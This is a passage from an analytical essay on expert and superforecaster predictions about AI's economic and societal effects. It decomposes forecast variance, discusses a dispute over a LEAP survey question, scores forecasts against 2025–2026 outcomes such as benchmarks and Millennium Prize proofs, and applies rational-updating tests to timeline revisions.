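The same people answered for both cases, so a habit of giving wide or narrow ranges can't explain the difference. The effect varies by outcome. Economists think rapid AI progress would make growth and the distribution of wealth much harder to predict by 2030, but would barely affect uncertainty about a typical household's income.

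By 2050 the ranges are wide even without rapid AI progress. The standard deviation for labour-force participation is 6.4 points under slow or moderate progress and 8.2 under rapid progress. The true figure for the rapid case must be larger than 8.2, because about 14% of the pooled distribution's probability lies below the 45% cap. Economists' median forecast of participation in 2050 is 58.3% unconditionally and 55.0% under rapid progress, compared with 62.6% in January 2025.

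Economists consider rapid progress unlikely, so the possibility adds only modestly to their overall uncertainty. The unconditional standard deviation of growth to 2030 is 1.49 points, about 10% more than if progress is slow or moderate.

### Averages over five years

These figures are for average growth over five years, so they don't show how much economists expect growth to vary from year to year. For example, an economist who thinks growth will be either 1% every year or 6% every year has a very wide distribution but expects no year-to-year variation.

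A five-year average should be easier to forecast than a single year, because good and bad years partly cancel out. If g is the underlying growth rate and σ² the variance of each year's independent shock, then

Var(five-year average) = Var(g) + σ² / 5

With a yearly shock of 2 points, the value used earlier for ordinary conditions, shocks contribute only 0.8 to the variance. The rest must come from doubt about g, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 point under slow or moderate progress and 1.8 points under rapid progress. In the earlier growth calculations, a forecaster who trusts the historical record had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and one who seriously doubts it had 2 points. The economists' pooled forecasts imply a value between these two under slow or moderate progress and close to 2 points under rapid progress.

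For comparison, the Philadelphia Fed's panel gives an 80% interval for growth in 2027 that spans about 3.5 points. If yearly shocks were the only source of uncertainty, an interval for a five-year average would be less than half as wide, at about 1.6 points. The pooled economists' unconditional interval spans 3.8 points. Some of these economists may have given a single-year range without allowing for the averaging, which would exaggerate their doubt about the long-run rate.

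### Four sources of spread

A pooled distribution can be wide because the scenarios differ, because each forecaster is unsure, or because forecasters disagree. Applying the law of total variance three times separates these sources of spread.

Let Y be the outcome, R the scenario (rapid or not) and I a forecaster picked at random. The law first splits the variance of Y into the average variance within the scenarios and the variance between their means. Within a given scenario, the variance splits again by forecaster:

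Var(Y | R) = E(Var(Y | R, I) | R) + Var(E(Y | R, I) | R)

On the right are each forecaster's own uncertainty about the scenario's effects and the disagreement between forecasters about those effects.

The variance between the scenarios is simpler, because there are only two of them. Let d be the distance between their pooled means, and let pᵢ be the probability that forecaster i gives to rapid progress. Then

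Var(E(Y | R)) = d² · E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) + d² · Var(pᵢ)

The term with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and is zero for someone who is certain. The term with Var(pᵢ) measures how much forecasters disagree about the odds. Both terms are proportional to d², so even strong disagreement about AI progress adds nothing to the variance of growth if growth would be the same in both scenarios.

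The survey's appendix illustrates this with two invented forecasters, who have equal weight.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A counts for four fifths of the pool in the rapid scenario, because A gives it four times B's probability, so the pooled mean there is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario, A's weight is 0.6 / 1.5, or 40%, and the pooled mean is 2.24%. The distance d between the two means is 5.36 points, and its square is 28.7.

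- Uncertainty about effects: 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.47
- Disagreement about effects: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19
- Uncertainty about the scenario: 28.7 × 0.165 = 4.74
- Disagreement about the scenario: 28.7 × 0.0225 = 0.65

The total is 6.05, and the two scenario terms make up 89% of it, so for A and B the speed of AI is the main unknown. The economists' actual answers showed almost the opposite.

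| Share of variance | Invented forecasters | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The scenarios account for only 5% of the variance in growth to 2030. The share is 7% or less for every group and economic quantity the team calculated it for, in both 2030 and 2050.

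### Is the speed of AI the main unknown?

Economists in the survey disagree about growth mainly because they expect different economic effects from the same AI progress. Differences over those effects account for about 98% of their total disagreement, and differences over how likely each scenario is account for only about 2%. They do disagree about the scenarios, with a quarter of them giving rapid progress at most a 6.7% chance and another quarter at least 20%. These results are evidence against the view of Cunningham (2025), whom the Forecasting Research Institute quotes, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

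The result depends heavily on d. For economists, the pooled mean under rapid progress is only about 1 point above the mean in the other case. The next table keeps the reported standard deviations within each case and changes only the gap between the means and the chance of rapid progress.

| Gap between the means | Scenarios' share of variance, 14% chance of rapid progress | Scenarios' share, 50% chance |
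|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 8% |
| 3 points | 34% | 44% |
| 6 points | 67% | 76% |

Raising the chance of rapid progress to one half makes little difference if the gap is 1 point. But if economists are wrong about the gap, the speed of AI progress could easily be the largest source of variance. Someone who expects growth of 30% under rapid progress would attribute nearly all the variance to which scenario occurs. The survey therefore measures what matters given these respondents' view of the economy, not whether that view is right. The institute suggests that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data displayed prominently in the survey.

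Several choices in the analysis also lower the share of variance attributed to the scenarios. The analysis combines slow and moderate progress, so the difference between them counts as variance within a scenario. Treating economists' median growth forecasts as the means of three separate cases would raise the share from 5% to about 8%. The "rapid" label also covers everything from AI that narrowly meets the description to AI far beyond it, so two economists who expect different kinds of AI will seem to disagree about economics. The institute acknowledges this but thinks the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

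Removing inconsistent answers may matter more. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but states an unconditional standard deviation of only 1.5. The rapid scenario alone would contribute 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to the variance, which is more than the stated total of 2.25. The slow-or-moderate case would need a negative variance, so the team dropped such answers, including 22% of the AI experts' answers about growth to 2030. Dropped answers tend to come from people who think rapid progress is likely or its effects very uncertain. The remaining AI experts had a standard deviation of 1.90 points under rapid progress, slightly below the economists', even though AI experts as a group had reached the cap.

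Although the scenarios account for a small share of the variance, news about AI could still change how uncertain economists are about growth. If they learned that progress would be slow or moderate, the variance of their forecasts would fall by 17%. If they learned that it would be rapid, the case that concerns policymakers most, the variance would rise by 75%. The 5% is the average reduction, weighted by the chances of the two kinds of news.

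### LEAP: half uncertainty, half disagreement

The institute also runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, or waves. The panel has 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute asks five or six questions each month and pays prizes for accuracy where it can check the answers. For most quantities it asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th and 75th bound the middle half of a person's distribution.

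The experts are not a random sample either. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Reweighting the responses to correct for both differences hardly changed the main results.

One question asks what share of US working hours generative AI will assist. The median expert's forecast for 2030 is 18%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7% to 35%. The pooled standard deviation grows from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, and disagreement among them accounts for the rest. Across all LEAP questions that allow the calculation, uncertainty accounts for 49% of the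 variation and disagreement for 51%. In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement accounted for only 16%.

The kind of question probably explains much of this difference. Forecasters of US growth share a long record of rates near 2% or 3%, and few predict rates far from that range. LEAP's questions are often about quantities that have only begun to grow, where small differences in the assumed pace compound. Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. That share would reach 17% by the end of 2030 if it doubled every year, but only 3% if it grew by half every year. Experts' median forecasts are similarly spread out, with a quarter at 10% or less and another quarter at 40% or more.

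The economic survey supports this explanation. Its respondents disagree more when the questions concern less familiar conditions. Disagreement about effects accounts for 12% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labour-force participation in 2030 and 40% for 2050. Among AI experts, the share for 2050 is 62%. The share is also higher under rapid progress. In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, it is 14% under slow or moderate progress and 25% under rapid progress. The two surveys also asked for different percentiles, so the comparison is not exact.

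In February 2026, LEAP asked its panel some of the economic survey's questions. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice that of the economists in the other survey. Both groups had the same median forecast of growth to 2030, 2.5%, but the LEAP economists gave wider ranges, with median 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.6% and 5.0% rather than 1.0% and 4.0%. Most of the extra width must come from something other than expecting faster AI, such as LEAP's economists tending to give wider ranges in general. For the typical economist in the earlier calculation, doubling the chance of rapid progress widens the 80% range only from 3.0 to 3.2 points, while the LEAP range spans 4.4.

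### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

Rich and Tracy found that disagreement among the European Central Bank's forecasters did not rise and fall with their uncertainty, and the economists' answers about AI lead to the same conclusion. A survey of point forecasts is therefore not enough to measure uncertainty. The table converts the variance shares into standard deviations.

| Economists' unconditional forecasts | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
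|---|---|---|
| GDP growth to 2030 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| GDP growth to 2050 | 1.9 points | 1.0 points |
| Labour-force participation in 2030 | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Labour-force participation in 2050 | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |

For both quantities, the variance from each economist's own uncertainty roughly doubles between 2030 and 2050. The variance from disagreement between economists rises 2.5 times for growth but almost 10 times for participation. Someone who saw only the point forecasts would therefore greatly overestimate how much uncertainty about participation increases. They would also badly underestimate uncertainty about growth to 2030, because the economists' forecasts are close together even though each economist thinks their own could easily be wrong.

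Disagreement among experts is still informative. If economists with similar training reach very different conclusions about work in 2050, some of them must be badly wrong, whatever ranges they state. A policymaker who consults only one of them would not see this.

### A disputed question about scenarios

LEAP's first wave used almost the same three scenarios as the economic survey, but it asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented these numbers as the chances that the scenarios would occur.

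A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 10 = 27.5%, but the median share is 10%. A panelist who reports the expected share also gives the same answer as someone who is sure that 27.5% will choose "rapid". Since many panelists probably misread the question as one about probability, nobody can tell what the average of 23% measures.

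The post also criticises the choice of scenarios. Even "slow" progress includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that handles half of day-long programming jobs. Respondents could not choose a standstill, and calling so much progress "slow" may have led them to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that the question was never meant to cover extreme possibilities. Asking about the panel's later judgement, the author said, lets the institute reward accurate answers. The author also agreed that the results needed the qualification "best matching".

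By December 2, 2025, the institute had rewritten the result as a prediction about panelists' votes and made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction affects one of 18 questions. It does not affect the split between uncertainty and disagreement, because that split comes from questions with percentiles.

The economic survey largely avoids the problem with votes because its respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. Its 14% for rapid progress is therefore easier to interpret than LEAP's 23%. But it uses the same ambitious "slow" scenario and also lacks a fourth option.

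### Dates and upper tails

Some LEAP questions ask when something will happen, which gives a distribution over years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every professional occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100. If that does happen, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

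These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is therefore some years later than 2050, and the middle half of the distribution extends beyond 2065. For someone planning five years ahead, the useful number is the small probability that AGI arrives within that time, but three widely spaced dates give a poor estimate of it.

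In the same wave, experts gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier inventions. They gave only a 35% chance to the most likely level, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave another 35% in total to the two levels above it, which include agriculture and the rise of humans, and the remaining 30% to lower levels.

A forecast with a moderate median can also have a long upper tail. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For the United States in the same scenario, the economists in the other survey gave a median of 3.5% and a median 90th percentile of 7%. The groups and questions differ,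 but the LEAP experts put noticeable probability on the range of growth rates that the economic survey's cap compressed.

LEAP has also asked about extreme outcomes at AI companies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists forecast when there will first be three companies that each have at most five employees and are worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032, but only 5% by the end of 2027.

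### Catastrophes and other severe harms

The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, focused on harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters say 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts give a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Together, these two answers imply roughly a 15% or 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The events forecasters mentioned most were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

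The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the long-run risk by five and the risk by 2030 by about 12. The near-term ratio is uncertain, because people find it hard to judge chances below 1%. The post criticising LEAP cites an earlier survey by the institute that asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds alongside familiar examples such as lightning. The difference between 0.08% and, say, 0.02% is therefore not very informative.

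The answers about cybercrime are easier to compare with recorded data. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. The $24 billion gap between the two medians is about as large as the $23 billion gap between the median and the 75th percentile under rapid progress. Economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 show a similar pattern. Their slow and rapid medians are 1.3 percentage points apart, and the 75th percentile of their pooled distribution under rapid progress is also about 1.3 points above its median.

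Forecasters also see politics as a source of extreme outcomes. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040, but gives about a 25% chance of at least two more if AI progress is rapid. Respondents who expected more argued that AI strengthens surveillance and censorship and widens the range of political outcomes, mostly toward less democracy.

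The variance of growth is a poor measure of such dangers, as the earlier example of a rare AI incident showed. Three percentiles also miss them, because an event with a 1% chance lies far below the 10th percentile. Surveys therefore need separate questions about catastrophes.

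## Forecasts checked against what happened

Experts can estimate the range of outcomes, but their ranges may be too narrow, too high or too low. Researchers can check for these errors once the outcomes are known.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The simplest check is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated prediction intervals. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes, their width is about right. If the variance of outcomes doubled and the forecaster didn't widen the intervals, coverage would drop to about 64%.

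Low coverage can also come from forecasts that are wide enough but centered on the wrong value. A researcher can distinguish this from forecasts that are too narrow by plotting a histogram of where each outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution, with an outcome at the 90th percentile counted as 0.9. If the forecaster is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the histogram is flat. The values pile up at both ends if the distributions are too narrow, and only at the top end if they are centered too low.

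The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) combines aim and width in one number, and lower is better. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose growth turns out to be 3%. A forecaster who was certain of 2% scores 1. One who thought 1% and 3% equally likely scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one who was certain of 3% scores 0.

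The next table assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The four forecasters also use bell curves, but three of them make a mistake.

| Forecaster | Outcomes below the 80% interval | Inside | Above | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Aims 0.9 points too low | 1% | 63% | 35% | 0.79 |
| States half the true variance | 18% | 64% | 18% | 0.58 |
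| States twice the true variance | 3.5% | 93% | 3.5% | 0.58 |

Coverage is nearly the same for the forecaster whose forecasts are centered too low and the one who states half the true variance, but almost all of the first forecaster's misses fall on one side. The average CRPS hardly changes when the stated width is wrong. Anyone checking whether the future has become more variable should therefore look at the histogram as well as an overall score.

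Judging whether a forecaster is calibrated takes many outcomes. If a calibrated forecaster gives twenty 80% intervals on unrelated subjects, there is only a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will contain the outcome. But questions about AI in the same year are related, because a single breakthrough can push many answers up together. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, twenty questions carry about as much information as three unrelated ones. Even a forecaster with reasonable ranges could, by bad luck, have a year in which nearly every outcome lands too high.

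### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they expected unusually fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

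| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
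| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If each outcome were equally likely to fall above or below the median, five or more would be above it 23% of the time, so the survey provides little evidence that the forecasts were biased in one direction. Medians alone give no information about the width of the forecast ranges.

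The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact even though the score rose twentyfold. Part of that rise came around the time of the survey, when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24%, and some respondents were still reasoning from older figures.

Out-of-date figures also account for much of the largest miss. The median respondent expected AI companies' revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the $4.7 billion given in the survey, but that number used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 figure at about $6.4 billion. Growth of 3.4-fold from there would have reached nearly $22 billion, so about 40% of the $14 billion error came from the outdated starting figure. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

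Another cause of the Cybench miss is that many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these could attract scrutiny. They were therefore forecasting what companies would report as well as what the models could do.

The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The *Brier score* measures such forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is

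(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

That score is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Still, if the three probabilities were right and the events independent, all three would happen 12% of the time. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One year of benchmark results was not enough to show which group had the better long-term view.

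### Forecasts for 2026

In its eighth wave, the expert panel LEAP forecast a measure of AI ability by METR. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

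The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, that was about 89% of the growth the median expert had expected by December. The record can't fall, so it will end the year above at least the public's median forecast.

The forecast seems to have been too low, but this result can't show whether each expert's range was too narrow. An expert who gave a median of 3.4 hours could also have given 10 hours a good chance. Progress also comes in jumps as new models are released, and the size of one jump is a poor guide to the pace over a year.

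The people with the fastest published forecasts, by contrast, expected faster progress than occurred. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls that its timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, finds that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The group's largest error was expecting public attention to AI to grow much faster than it did. The forecasters graded themselves, and the result depends on which measures they chose and how they averaged them.

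Before 2025, AI had mostly done better at mathematics than forecasters expected. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium Prize Problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

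### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median probability that this would happen by the end of 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

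AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems within about 15 months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which shows that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Members of the community around Lean, a computer proof-checking language, certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

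LEAP's question has not resolved, however. Under Murphy and colleagues' published rule, a "Yes" requires credible reports from the Clay institute that AI, or people who say they had substantial help from AI, found a solution. A majority of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important and probably couldn't have come about without AI. Without credible reports from Clay, the answer is "No".

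Clay is slow by design. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), it considers a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In late November 2026, MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* showed that Clay listed both problems as "active". Clay had called Navier–Stokes "apparently" settled on September 11, but its president, Martin Bridson, said of the prize for the Riemann hypothesis that "we haven't decided", in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

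A journal would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028 for Clay's two-year wait to end before LEAP's deadline. That leaves time, but Clay took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The answer may also depend on how strictly LEAP's organisers read their rule, which requires a credible report, not a prize.

| If the question resolves | Brier score for 20.4% | Brier score for 50% |
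|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| No | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The experts could therefore get an excellent score for an event that surprised most of them. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, had read Clay's rules and gave only 2% for the end of 2027, because a proof would have had to appear before the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Fear of delays at Clay may also explain some of the low answers for 2030. If a panelist thought Clay had only a 50% chance of confirming a solution in time, an answer of 20% would imply a 40% chance that someone solves the problem.

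Even if every panelist ignored the fine print and meant 20% for the mathematics alone, one success proves little, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Suppose someone thinks the panel is equally likely to be calibrated, with a true chance of 20%, or to badly underestimate AI, with a true chance of 60%. The success is three times as likely in the second case, so that person should raise the probability that the panel underestimates AI from 50% to 75%.

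The panel's forecast looks worse because the success came early. If its 20% probability were spread evenly over the years to 2030, only about 4% would fall before September 2026. But people picked out this question afterwards because the result was striking, which makes it weaker evidence of a poor forecast. Among ten independent events that each have a 20% chance, at least one will happen 89% of the time.

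A forecast of the date gives more to check than a single probability. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Its 17 forecasters put the median at December 2035 and gave 26.5% to dates before 2030. If a journal accepts OpenAI's proof in time, the outcome will fall somewhere in the earliest quarter or so of their distribution. That would be sooner than they expected but well short of a freak event. A larger group of 230 had given a 38% chance to AI in another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020)

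The two proofs, together with the Olympiad, Cybench and METR's task lengths, suggest that experts tend to underestimate what AI can do in mathematics and software. Their errors are mostly in one direction, as in the second row of the table of forecasters above. They can correct this bias by raising their forecasts, and it is not evidence that outcomes have become more spread out.

### Testing forecasts by their revisions

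Checking a forecast for 2030 or 2040 against the outcome takes years, but researchers can test forecasters sooner by looking at how they revise their forecasts. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that a rational forecaster's squared revisions must on average equal the fall in the forecaster's uncertainty.

Let p be today's probability of an event and q the probability after some news arrives. A rational forecaster can't expect to revise upward, since that would be a reason to raise p at once, so the expected value of q is p. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is its variance, p(1 − p). It follows that

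E((q − p)²) = E(q²) − p² = p(1 − p) − E(q(1 − q))

The left side is the expected squared revision and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which falls to zero when they learn the answer. The squared revision is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

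The same holds for a quantity such as a growth rate or a date. By the law of total variance, today's variance equals the average variance that will remain after the news plus the variance of the revised mean. So the more the news is expected to move the mean, the less uncertainty will remain on average.

If people's beliefs move too much for the fall in their uncertainty, they are overreacting to news or their stated distributions were too narrow to begin with. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied this test to what Americans expect to earn. The average movement in beliefs was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty, when in theory it should be no more than 100%. They simulated careless answers and found that these alone were unlikely to produce such a large gap.

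### Changing dates at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach several milestones and publishes its revisions. One is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reports these changes over about three months:

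| Forecaster | Old median | New median | Change | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | About 1.4 years | 2.0 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | About 1.6 years | 2.6 |

Whether a revision of well over a year in three months was too large depends on how uncertain the forecasters were beforehand. If Kokotajlo's distribution had a standard deviation of five years, its variance was 25. Under the rule, the variance should fall by 2.0 on average, which would lower the standard deviation to 4.8 years, a barely noticeable change. If the standard deviation was only two years, the same fall in variance would lower it to 1.4 years.

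The group's distributions seem to be nearer the wide end. In the mid-2026 update, a third member of the team gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The April revisions are modest compared with that spread. But Kokotajlo is more confident than this colleague. The rule also holds only on average over many revisions, so two changes can't show that anyone is irrational.

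The reasons for the revision also matter, since the rule is about news. Kokotajlo cites newly measured models and a faster trend in METR's task lengths, with an estimated doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. At a doubling every 4 months, this change alone brings the date forward by about 6 months, more than a third of the total revision. The lower requirement was a new opinion about how capable an automated coder must be, prompted by an impressive model, and opinions of that kind can easily change back.

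By the summer the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier, and AI Futures Project described its members as somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo had estimated the date from task lengths, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from company revenue, and was struck that all three gave almost the same answer. A rational forecaster's uncertainty should fall like this as evidence comes in. But Kokotajlo made all three estimates, and they share many assumptions about AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be.

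The same update makes the test harder to continue. The group decided that its dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Its supplementary documents had implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but the members hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed they didn't. A *conditional forecast* like this leaves out a source of uncertainty, so its spread can shrink because the question changed, even if nobody has learned anything.

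Forecasts of dates also differ from most other forecasts because their distributions have a long tail of late years. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether uncertainty should be lower in a year's time, the group replied in the comments that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up. If progress is slower than expected, the probability moves into later years and spreads out over more of them. It is therefore normal for uncertainty to rise after slow progress, as long as fast progress reduces it by more on average.

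### LEAP's panelists after nine months

In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

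Many individuals changed their forecasts by more than these averages. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. The average squared revision must therefore be above 0.26. The experts' average shift of 0.20 accounts for only 0.04 of that (0.20 squared), so most of the movement came from differences between individual revisions.

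If the panelists were rational, their own variances should have fallen by at least 0.26 on average. The institute has not published individual variances, but the experts' averaged answers from 2026 allow a rough comparison. They put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. If most of the remaining 30% went to level 7 and some to level 6, the variance is about 1.3. That figure includes disagreement between experts, so the typical expert's own variance must be smaller. A fall of 0.26 would then mean that panelists resolved at least a sixth of their uncertainty about 2040 in nine months.

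That would be a lot of movement, possibly too much, but it wouldn't show that experts overreact to AI news. They had all lived through the same nine months, yet more than one in ten lowered their answers sharply while AI was advancing quickly. Some probably forgot what they had said the first time, or read the scale differently. This noise adds to the measured movement without reducing anyone's uncertainty, and the institute would need each panelist's two distributions to separate it from real changes of mind.

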